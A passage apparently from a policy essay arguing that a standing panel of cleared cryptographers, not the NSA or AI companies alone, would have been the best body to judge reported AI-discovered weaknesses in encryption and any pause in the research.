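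Intelligence officials worried instead that China might steal the work. A pause would leave less to steal and could give banks and hospitals more time to replace vulnerable encryption. But if these discoveries depend mainly on how capable a company's models are, a rival six months behind might need only about six months to catch up.

A cleared panel could check whether the weaknesses are real, estimate how much computing power an attack would need, and compare the time a pause might gain with the time the upgrades will take. Officials would decide whether to ask for the pause. A mathematical argument is also easier for a few experts to check than a benchmark, which depends on assumptions about attackers.

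The NSA is a poor choice to judge this alone, because it breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. A weakness that endangers a bank could be valuable to the agency. The companies also have their own interests, since they want to continue their research and avoid frightening their customers.

A new committee or an ordinary JASON study would have been too slow. A standing panel with a few cleared cryptographers could have started as soon as the companies told the government, months before the public heard anything. The panel would have needed permission from the companies as well as the NSA, because the companies owned the findings.

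The panel could then have published its own short statement on 5 December. Instead, people who wanted to know whether their bank's encryption was safe had to rely on two AI companies and the White House, which circulated the companies' statement.
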